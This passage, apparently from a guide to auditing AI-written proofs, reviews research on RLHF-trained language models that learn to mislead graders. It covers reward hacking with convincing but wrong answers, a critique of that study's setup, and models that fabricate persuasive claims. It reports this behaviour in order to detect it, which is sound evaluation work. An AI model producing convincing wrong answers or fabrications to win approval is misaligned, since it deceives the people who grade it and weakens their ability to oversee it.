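For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The same restriction is worth using in an audit of proofs. Without it, the mistakes left after training would come from harder problems than the mistakes before training, and experts might miss more of them for that reason alone.

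The experiment's conclusions are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the reading passages so short that the policy couldn't have worked out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage. Under these conditions, the policy can't get more reward by answering correctly, so it learns to write answers that sound correct.

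When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer policy model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only the reading task with the general-purpose reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They still think training on human approval can plausibly teach a model to mislead, but they think the published effects are much too large.

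The faulty version is still a useful warning for anyone grading proofs. A reward model that isn't given the passage can judge only whether the argument sounds right, and much the same is true of a grader that has no reference solution to a problem it can't solve.

A newer study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), trained models to persuade and then tested how well they recognised false claims they had made up. As training went on, the fabrications became easier to spot, but the models became worse at spotting them. They also did worse when judging a claim in the role of the persuader than when asked about it directly. The models themselves were the judges, so the test doesn't show whether people would be fooled. But it is a reason to use a copy of the model saved before training for any self-checks, rather than the trained model.

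An audit can measure how persuasive wrong proofs are by asking each expert for a verdict after ten minutes and another after as long as they need. If training raises the share of wrong proofs that pass the quick reading but fail the slow one, the trained model's mistakes have become harder to spot.
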